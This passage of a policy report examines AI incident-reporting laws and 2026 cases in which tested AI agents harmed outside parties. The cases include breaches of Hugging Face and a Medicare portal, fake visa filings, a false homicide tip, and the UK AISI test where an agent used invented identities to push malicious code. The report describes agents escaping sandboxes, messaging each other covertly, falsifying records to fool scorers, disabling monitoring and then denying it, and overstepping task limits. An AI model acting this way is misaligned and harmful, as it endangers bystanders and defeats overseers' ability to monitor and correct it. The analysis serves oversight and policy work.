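The EU AI Office is the only AI safety institute that receives these reports. It can also evaluate models, so it could read a report about an agent and then test whether the agent still fails in the same way. California's emergency office and New York's financial regulator have no testing role under these laws. They could send reports to the US center but are not required to. California's list of permitted recipients does not mention foreign governments, so the UK institute could not count on seeing a report about a model it was testing.

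The US center could gain a larger role without a new state law. Both states may let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if its reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's and it is meant to address catastrophic risk. Even voluntary federal guidance might qualify. California might then receive no reports from developers that followed the federal standard. New York would still require a copy of any report due under that standard, sent at the same time as the one to federal authorities.

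### One event under every rule

Suppose that in February 2027 a large American developer tests an agent's hacking skills. A setup mistake gives the agent access to the internet, and it enters an outside company's system and reads some files. The developer's staff notice within an hour and stop the test, and the company finds no lasting damage.

Under the OECD's definitions, the intrusion is probably a hazard, since it could plausibly have led to harm. If the files held personal data, it might have broken a law that protects fundamental rights, which would make it an incident. Anyone could report it on the common form, but reporting would be voluntary.

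Article 73 would almost certainly not apply, because an agent in a hacking test does not usually belong to one of the Act's high-risk categories, and any high-risk rules that did cover it would probably not be in force yet.

The EU's duty for the largest models is harder to apply. The Code's five-day category includes cyberattacks, and the agent has carried one out, although the developer could dispute whether an hour of unauthorised reading was "serious". The developer might also claim an exemption, because the Act does not cover research, testing or development of a model before the developer puts it on the market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. That defence is weak if the agent uses a model already on sale in the EU, and the developer should then report within five days. The defence is much stronger if the model is unreleased. The Commission could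 reply that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but that exclusion seems to concern planned trials rather than accidents.

California would not require a report on these facts. Nobody gained access to the model's weights, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The developer arguably lost control of the agent, though the law does not define loss of control, but no one was hurt. The agent also went through an open connection without deceiving anybody.

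The result could change if the agent hid its activity from the developer's monitoring, because the incident might then qualify as deception. The exception for tests would probably not apply, because the developer designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. But the deception would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer would make the first judgement about that. If it decided that the risk had increased, it would have 15 days to tell California and 72 hours to tell New York, provided the model was developed, deployed or operating there. Otherwise, the two states might never learn of the incident.

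Federal law would add little. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports no general duty for developers to disclose dangerous behaviour discovered in testing. But a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has a law on breaches of certain personal data. The outside company might therefore have to notify its customers about the intrusion, while the developer that caused it had no duty to tell any American authority.

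This example closely resembles the 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. California officials concluded that the breach fell below the state's threshold, but OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

If the same setup mistake had instead led the agent to enter a hospital's system and cause a patient's death, the developer would probably have had to report it to both states, and to the EU if the Act applied. Laws that require reports only after an injury therefore produce little evidence about mistakes that happen to do no damage.

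### Proposals for better rules

Researchers broadly support incident reporting, but Wei and Heim found that the proposals for it differ in design and sometimes conflict. Much of the disagreement is about what a report is for. A short report may be enough to warn an emergency office, while an engineer trying to prevent a repeat needs much more detail.

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sets out standard contents for compulsory reports. Dixon and Frase had previously proposed a "hybrid" system that would combine compulsory, voluntary and citizen reporting. In their design, voluntary and citizen reports would follow the format of the compulsory ones. If a developer, a hospital and a patient all described the same failure, the shared format would let an analyst match their accounts and see what each had missed.

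California and New York have two of the three channels, since developers must report incidents and members of the public can choose to. But the states require only four items, far fewer than the OECD's 29 questions, and neither the state laws nor the OECD's compulsory questions require the model's version. New York could fix this without new legislation, because its office may make rules and consider requiring more information after an incident. GovAI's proposals would also make near misses and events during testing reportable.

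*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, considers how California should carry out SB 53. The law relies on developers to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and gives public bodies ways to check that evidence. Singer and colleagues note that governments may adopt bad rules if they act before they understand the risks, but may leave people unprotected if they wait. They argue that early decisions, including how officials sort incoming information about incidents, will shape the system for years. They also warn that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

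Because the high threshold limits reports to disasters, officials will have few to sort but also little to verify. If no developer reports a critical safety incident in 2026, California's first annual summary could contain no incidents from developers. Readers could not tell whether the models had behaved well, the definition had excluded most failures, or companies had failed to report.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) objects to the focus on frontier developers. It argues that New York's computing threshold cannot account for the risks of agents, which also depend on how independently an agent acts, where it is deployed and what tools it has. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of training tokens. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion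 tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so New York's law would not cover it. The law would cover the same model trained on twice as many tokens, although a company could give either one the same access to its payroll.

Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to extend beyond a model's original developer to the other companies involved in putting it to use. Their strongest example is a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that open-weight models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers and in this case adapts as it goes. The original developer of an open-weight model may never see what users do with it, so a reporting duty on that developer would not produce a report.

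That would bring in far more organisations. Matias and Zhang say that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. If 1% of 200,000 tools each produced one report a year, a state office would receive 2,000 reports annually. The office would need a way to find the important ones, and many small companies would need help writing theirs. Matias and Zhang propose infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, along with standards for reports and post-incident analysis.

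They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, can give it an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that no reliable method prevents this. The UK institute's cheating study supports this concern, since the models there did not consistently admit what they had done. Investigators therefore need records of an agent's actions, but neither state has to request them on its reporting form.

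Matias and Zhang write that the RAISE Act requires regular audits, but the final law, which takes effect in January, does not. New York's office will depend heavily on what developers choose to tell it, which strengthens the case for wider reporting.

Matias and Zhang call for strong rules on conflicts of interest, which will be hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which must submit them.

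## Company incidents that tested the reporting rules, June to December 2026

Four incidents in the second half of 2026 showed how these rules work in practice. In each, an AI agent being tested or used internally at a developer acted on an outside organisation's real computer systems, although nobody had told it to. No American state law clearly required any of the incidents to be reported, and lawyers disagree about whether EU law did.

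The most serious incident was a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI explained in an August technical report that it had been testing its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models found a way out, and between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of Hugging Face's live systems and copied some private data.

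A few weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament.

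The other two cases involved Anthropic. In the first, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August according to *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026). The department processed none of them. In the second case, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) dates the tip to 18 July.

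| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Visa applications | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| When it happened | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time | One in May, 19 in August | 18 July |
| Developer noticed | 20 July | By 12 August | No date found | Late September |
| Affected party told | 20 July | 10 September | By 9 October | 7 October |
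| A government told | EU AI Office; no date found | 10 September (the victim was a government agency) | By 9 October | 7 October (city police); White House by 9 October |
| Public learned | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | By 24 September, from the Australian government | 9 October, from Anthropic | 9 October, from the police and Anthropic |
| Who investigated | Both companies, CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI and Australian agencies | Anthropic | Anthropic |
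| Event to noticing | 9 days | At most 54 days | Unknown | 65 to 74 days |
| Noticing to telling the affected party | Same day | At least 29 days | Unknown | 7 to 16 days |
| Event to telling the affected party | 9 days | 83 days | At most 161 days for the first application | 81 days |

Some accounts, including Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), give the time between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email as 84 days. That figure is based on the American date of the breach, 18 June, and the Australian date of the email's arrival, 10 September. The actual gap was slightly under 83 days.

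### Detection and notification

A tighter reporting deadline would have made no difference in the Hugging Face case, because the nine-day delay was in noticing the incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face the day it made the connection and told the public the next day. In the Philadelphia case, too, at least 65 of the 81 days passed before Anthropic knew there was anything to report.

Reporting deadlines generally start when a developer discovers an incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* makes this point about the EU's reporting duties, and it also applies to California's and New York's. A developer that takes a year to discover an incident can still meet a 72-hour deadline, and one that searches its records carefully will have more to report than one that doesn't.

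The Medicare case is different because OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August and sent its email 29 days later. If California's 15-day limit had applied, the report would have been due on 27 August. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. New York's law would have discouraged waiting, since its deadline can start before the developer has confirmed an incident.

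The Australian government then added delays of its own. OpenAI had emailed a public address for reporting security weaknesses, which staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, checked once a day. They saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. According to Bot Mutiny, which cites the Guardian, Services Australia first asked OpenAI for more details on 22 September.

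OpenAI chose a poor route for such a serious message, but it is not obvious what a better one would have been. Services Australia had to fix the portal, so it needed to know first. The institute's staff were best placed to ask what the agent had been doing and whether it might have done the same elsewhere, but nothing ensured that the message reached them. Bot Mutiny reports that the agent had reached four Australian government systems. If developers had been required to copy such notices to a single monitored address at the institute, the nine days could have been cut to one or two.

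### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the breach. OpenAI's report describes three earlier signs of trouble:

- In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another in a shared software service, and some used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around 26 May.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents doing much the same during a hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
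- On 5 July, another alert revealed that agents had taken over the software service. OpenAI shut it down, blocked the known weaknesses and told the service's maker about one of them. It resumed hacking tests on 7 July.

The next day, agents found another way to leave messages and reached the internet again. Three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the messaging or its significance on 5 and 6 July. It also accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

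No state law required OpenAI to report these near misses, but a legal duty to report them might not have prevented the breach. A 72-hour deadline starting with the alert on 5 July would have expired on 8 July, leaving officials three days to understand the report and act on it. The report would have been more useful to other developers whose agents shared a similar service. OpenAI mainly needed the team that saw the messages in May to tell the people handling alerts in July.

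Hugging Face published its account of the breach on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about other agents on OpenAI's systems started the investigation that linked OpenAI to the breach. OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked about them, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of one of OpenAI's computers. Each company had held part of the explanation for several days before they compared records and solved the case.

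### Why California and the EU differed

GovAI reported that California officials placed the breach below the state's threshold. The officials did not explain their reasoning in detail, but the law suggests a likely explanation. Nobody was hurt and no catastrophe followed, so deception was the only one of the law's four categories that might apply.

The non-profit METR found that agents had studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained some falsification, all of it on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the records and mark them down for cheating. Deceiving a developer's scorer is arguably deceiving the developer, but the deception would qualify under the reporting rules only if it also showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Officials could reasonably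 conclude that it did not.

The result would probably have been the same under New York's law. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 with a 72-hour reporting deadline and essentially the same definition. The paper concludes that no AI breakout so far has clearly met these states' threshold.

The EU's threshold is lower, and OpenAI notified the EU AI Office. It may not have been obliged to. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach arguably caused none of the harms listed in the AI Act. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but this guidance is not binding.

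Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which seems to have been a preliminary inquiry. The Next Web reported in October, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

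The companies may have a good defence. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market covers such tests. This argument is harder to apply to the Hugging Face breach, which involved two models. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and the exemption fits it well. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much less, but OpenAI sells a version of it. Agents running on Sol executed code on one of Hugging Face's servers and copied a small amount of private data.

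If the exemption covers the research model and not Sol, the Commission could investigate only the smaller part of the breach. Under the lawyers' reading, the Act would also apply least when developers remove a model's safeguards to measure its abilities. Both OpenAI models were running without their usual safeguards when they attacked Hugging Face.

### METR's investigation

OpenAI also let outsiders examine what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 full transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

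The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had used the message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, written soon after the breach, relayed OpenAI's account that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked. The difference matters for prevention because moving the answers somewhere safer would stop agents from stealing them, but would do little to stop agents with impossible tasks from trying to trick the scorer.

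METR is unusually open about the limits of its work. Some of them concern the evidence:

- The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The earlier events in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems were out of scope.
- A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from their data.
- There was far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable".

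OpenAI also limited the investigation by choosing the dates it covered. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

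METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments. It also hoped to be invited back. The investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An official investigator with a legal right of access would not have had to consider whether developers would invite outsiders again.

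However, OpenAI gave the investigators more access than it had first agreed to. The original plan was a two-day visit, but after METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a more complete set of transcripts. A voluntary investigation can therefore be fairly thorough if the company is willing.

METR examined what the agents did but not how OpenAI's staff responded, which is the most important gap for anyone designing a reporting system. That left OpenAI alone to explain why staff let the test continue on 27 June and why the warnings from May did not reach the right people. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates but only a brief explanation, and OpenAI said in it that a separate review of how it responds to such incidents was still under way. METR did not see the report before publication or check its claims, so the public has no independent account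 of what the staff did.

### How the public found out

None of the four cases became public through a compulsory report. Hugging Face, the victim in the first case, disclosed it. The Australian government announced the Medicare breach after OpenAI told the government about it, and Anthropic chose to publish the other two cases.

Anthropic's disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), leaves out details that would be useful in an incident database. It groups the visa and police cases with several others that Anthropic considers to have had minimal real-world impact. It does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Philadelphia's police identified themselves in a statement, which CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip"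 from Anthropic AI* (2026). According to Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026), the visa applications prompted the first action of a new White House task force, although they had done no apparent damage.

By 16 October, OpenAI had also disclosed 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most dated from May or June. Its agents may have behaved worse in those months, but the dates could equally reflect which records OpenAI had searched. It had found the Medicare breach in a review of old training and test runs that it began after the Hugging Face incident.

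On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. The agents' behaviour looks closer to California's deception category than anything in the Hugging Face breach, although it would qualify only if it also showed an increased risk of catastrophe.

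These reports are much better than nothing, and OpenAI had little legal obligation to publish them. But a company that decides what to publish can leave things out. The Next Web reports that outside researchers accused OpenAI's agents of using at least ten sites the company had not disclosed. Google was less forthcoming. Its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Fischer and Presta write that Google did not tell the public until nearly two months later, when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

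### Incidents that nobody noticed

The known cases don't show how many others went undetected, and Anthropic's searches of its own records suggest that finding out is hard. On 30 July the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during hacking tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts with the help of AI agents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

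*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a much wider search that followed. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had its Claude model review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four incidents again is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. A scan that catches each incident with probability *p* will catch all four with probability *p*⁴, so even one that caught only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. On this evidence alone, the scan could still be missing about half of incidents. The four were also very similar, since all came from tests built by the same outside partner with the same mistake in the setup. Finding them again is therefore weak evidence about whether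 the scan would catch a different kind of incident.

One such incident is the Philadelphia tip, which the model sent in July but Anthropic noticed only in late September, after publishing the results of the scan. This does not contradict Anthropic's findings, because the company considers the case much less serious than the break-ins. But it shows that one of the largest searches of this kind could end with a false murder tip still unnoticed in a police department's files.

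Outsiders are also more likely to hear about an incident if the victim can detect and publicize it. Hugging Face had its own security staff, who could detect an intruder and publish what they found. A small business with nobody watching its logs might never learn that an agent had accessed its systems. The Philadelphia police had the false tip for more than eleven weeks before Anthropic told them that a model had written it.

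## The UK institute's own incident, July to December 2026

In late July 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, agents that the UK institute was testing acted against people unconnected to the test. AISI's public *Incident Report* describes how one agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win approval for it. The institute exists to find such behaviour before it reaches the public, so the case is good evidence about how well a government can host dangerous tests.

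### An open connection and a hard task

The institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that an agent tries to attack, usually to find a protected piece of data. Seven models made 122 runs in total on the two ranges. Each agent worked on a virtual machine that separated it from the institute's other systems but not from the internet. Staff had left the connection open so agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. They had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking, to measure the most each model could do. Both choices were common among testers at the time.

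The agents therefore didn't escape from anything, and none tried to attack the institute. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to an open-source project and used its invented identities to press a real maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in what it found online.

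The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only inside an isolated environment. The institute found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were careful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the actions as having "impacted real people and organizations". Both descriptions can be right, since a maintainer fending off several invented colleagues loses time even if the attack fails.

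### How often it happened

The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs affected | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

If the runs had been independent, nine affected runs out of 43 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5's rate. With ten affected runs across the two models, at least nine would come from Mythos 5 by chance only about 2% of the time.

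But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them. Runs that started after those messages appeared were therefore riskier than earlier ones. If, for example, four of the nine affected Mythos runs had gone wrong only because of what an earlier agent left behind, Mythos 5 would have started such behaviour unaided in five of 43 runs, or about 12%. The institute also ended every run when it discovered the problem, so some of the unaffected runs may have had less time to go wrong.

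The runs also had set-up errors in common. In several, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the permitted scope. This probably encouraged rule-breaking but can't fully explain it, because some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Most users do not ask a model to break into a network, and Anthropic's generally available models come with the cyber safeguards that the institute had switched off. The institute said the models it tested were not commercially available in that configuration. A company that gave a model broad internet access and an impossible task might see similar behaviour, but nobody can estimate how often from these 122 runs.

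The institute had some warning. Its cheating study, published on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, included a case that also combined a faulty task with a way onto the internet. The institute acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. No one had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because staff had not thought that models with alignment training needed the instruction.

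### The first hour and the next nine weeks

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious proposal. They treated it as a security incident, halted every related test and blocked the institute's staff from using its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

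The response was fast, but the alert came late. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, and nobody had set up monitoring of the runs in real time. If the agent had sent its data by a more ordinary route, general monitoring might have taken longer to detect it, or missed it.

Over the following days, staff reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and experts who read transcripts. They told GitHub, which hosted the software project, before telling the public. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service, and the two organisations removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had contacted. The institute also contacted other affected parties. It published its account and a longer technical report on 4 August, a week after the alert. It planned an outside review by METR, which also investigated the Hugging Face breach,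 but in August the two were still working out the scope.

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work. Staff had completed the first phase of improvements with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security. They had made the three changes promised in August:

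- **Internet access.** The institute had promised controls on what an agent in a cyber range can reach, and staff now have to justify giving it a connection at all.
- **Monitoring.** The August plan was for a system that watches each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- **Test design.** Staff were to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, limit in advance what it could do if so, and check that the intended solution works.

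The first change corrected an odd arrangement in which the institute used detailed network controls in all its evaluations except its cyber ranges, where skilled hacking agents worked without the developers' filters.

The pause also had a drawback, because developers kept releasing models. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new ones on 22 September, while the most dangerous kinds of cyber test were still on hold. If the institute had been the only body able to run those tests, its accident would have left the new models without them. A country that relies on one tester needs a plan for when that tester has to stop.

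### Whether the model thought the people were real

In August, the institute could not tell when, or whether, Mythos 5 had understood that it was acting against real people. The incident is more worrying if the model knew, because it would then have ignored a limit that its developer tried to train into it. If it believed it was attacking characters in an exercise, it still made a dangerous mistake.

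On 23 October, the institute and Anthropic each published an investigation of this question. In the institute's paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran models in simulated copies of the original test. They examined the models' actions and written reasoning, and also asked them directly about the scope of the task. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models produced similar but less prominent results.

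Neither simple explanation fits these findings well. Mythos 5 could give the right answer about the harm and still proceed, so its stated belief that everything was simulated may have been closer to an excuse than a reason. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make models harder to monitor. A supervisor who reads that an agent believes it is in a test may let it continue. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

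According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, and newer models behaved better. The institute and Anthropic disagreed about whether this improvement came from better training or from greater awareness of being evaluated. Better training should make a model safer in real use, but awareness of being evaluated might improve its behaviour only in tests.

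Anthropic called the institute's work an "independent report", and the institute described Anthropic's analysis as independent. The two investigations were independent of each other, which is useful where they agree. But the institute had run the test and Anthropic had trained the model, so both had an interest in what the investigations found.

### Testing without bystanders

The obvious way to protect bystanders is to simulate them, as the institute had already done with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that, in simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than previous OpenAI models had. This was broadly the same type of behaviour as in July, but no real maintainer was involved.

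A simulation is much safer, but its results are harder to interpret. An agent that decided its targets were fictional was wrong in July but would be right in a fully simulated test, so an attack there does not show what the model would do to real people.

A little algebra shows how wide the uncertainty can be. Let *s* be the share of runs in which the model believes that it is in a simulation. Let *a* be its attack rate in those runs and *b* its attack rate when it believes the people are real. The testers observe the overall rate:

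observed rate = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*

Suppose a model attacks in 20% of runs and believes half of the runs are simulations. If it attacks only in the runs it believes are simulations, *a* is 40% and *b* is zero. If it attacks only in the runs it believes are real, *a* is zero and *b* is 40%. An overall rate of 20% is therefore compatible with any *b* from zero to 40%. Testers could narrow this range by sorting the runs by what the model wrote about its situation, but Järviniemi and colleagues found those statements unreliable.

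This problem matters less for comparisons between models. If two models are equally likely to recognise the simulation, the one that attacks more often is probably riskier. GPT-6 Astra's higher attack rate is therefore cause for concern, unless the model was also much more likely than its predecessors to treat the people as fictional.

### Zero Energy

Simulation reduces a test's realism less when the test measures what a model can do rather than what it would choose to do, because a model that identifies a network as a copy still has to break into it. The institute's next major cyber test was a capability test of this kind.

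In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a new range, Zero Energy, the hardest the institute had built. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range, The Last Ones, which imitated an attack on a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy had stronger security, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the institute worked with the security firm SpecterOps for five months to design, build and secure the range, and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

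The institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. Constantin gives these results:

| Model | Runs solved | Typical time | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability.

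Twelve successes in 12 attempts do not prove that a model always succeeds, because a model that solves the range 78% of the time would still get that result about 5% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's record also excludes runs that did not finish. Even so, the change from no successes to no failures among completed runs is far too large to be explained by luck, and it happened within a single developer's line of models.

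The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Because models solved it so early, it will be less useful in future. When two models solve every completed run, their success rates no longer show which is better, so testers have to compare time and cost. Here the difference was still clear, as GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third as long as the other model and cost about two fifths as much. But a third model that also solved every run might be slightly or vastly more capable than GPT-6.2 Astra, and Zero Energy has no harder task that would show which. Running the test costs little compared with building it, since 12 runs at the typical cost for GPT-6.2 Astra come to about $2,000.

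Zero Energy's target was more realistic than those in earlier ranges, because real companies do not plant weaknesses for attackers to find. It was not designed to test how an agent treats bystanders. Fully evaluating a model like GPT-6.2 Astra therefore requires both kinds of test, and the bystander test is harder to make convincing without putting someone at risk.

### Who oversees the tester

A government tester can cause the kind of incident it is supposed to prevent, because some of its ordinary methods increase the danger. It looks for the most capable version of a model and gives it hostile tasks. It also asks developers to remove safeguards, since capability tests often require filters to be off, even though companies have their own reasons to keep them on.

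The reporting laws of the EU, California and New York place duties on companies that develop or provide AI systems. They do not clearly cover a government body that tests somebody else's model. In July, the UK institute investigated its own conduct, chose the organisation it wanted for the outside review and negotiated the review's scope with it. It also announced for itself when it was ready to resume. The NCSC's help was valuable, but it is part of the same government and works closely with the institute. When OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine after the Hugging Face breach, it was fair to criticise the limits on that review, and the same standard should apply to a public institute.

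The institute also described its conduct generously in places. It wrote that it had surfaced the behaviour "in a controlled evaluation", but the agents had reached strangers on the open internet, and general security monitoring raised the alert. Its claim that it had found the problem through its own procedures was better supported.

The institute's disclosure was still better than most of the developers' disclosures that summer. It published a detailed account seven days after the alert, while OpenAI took at least 29 days after documenting the Medicare breach to tell Australia about it. The institute also published the number of runs for the two models involved and for the whole test. Without those numbers, readers could not tell whether the 19 bad actions came from 122 runs or 122,000. It also admitted that its instructions were faulty and its judgement about internet access was outdated,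 which is what other testers most need to know to avoid a similar incident.

Some of this was easier for the institute than it would have been for a company. It caught the agents while the test was still running, and it had no customers to lose. It also might not have been able to keep the incident secret for long, because part of the attack took place on a public website, where a maintainer had already rejected it.

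But the institute could lose its access to developers' models. A few weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute early access. The reason remained unclear, but a tester that depends on developers' consent might disclose less next time.

Better oversight could be simple. An outside reviewer could choose which dates and decisions to examine, and could interview staff as well as read the agents' transcripts. The return to high-risk work could also require approval from someone outside the testing team. If the institute ever kept a national record of AI incidents, another body would need to handle the entries about the institute itself.

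### The debate about compulsory testing

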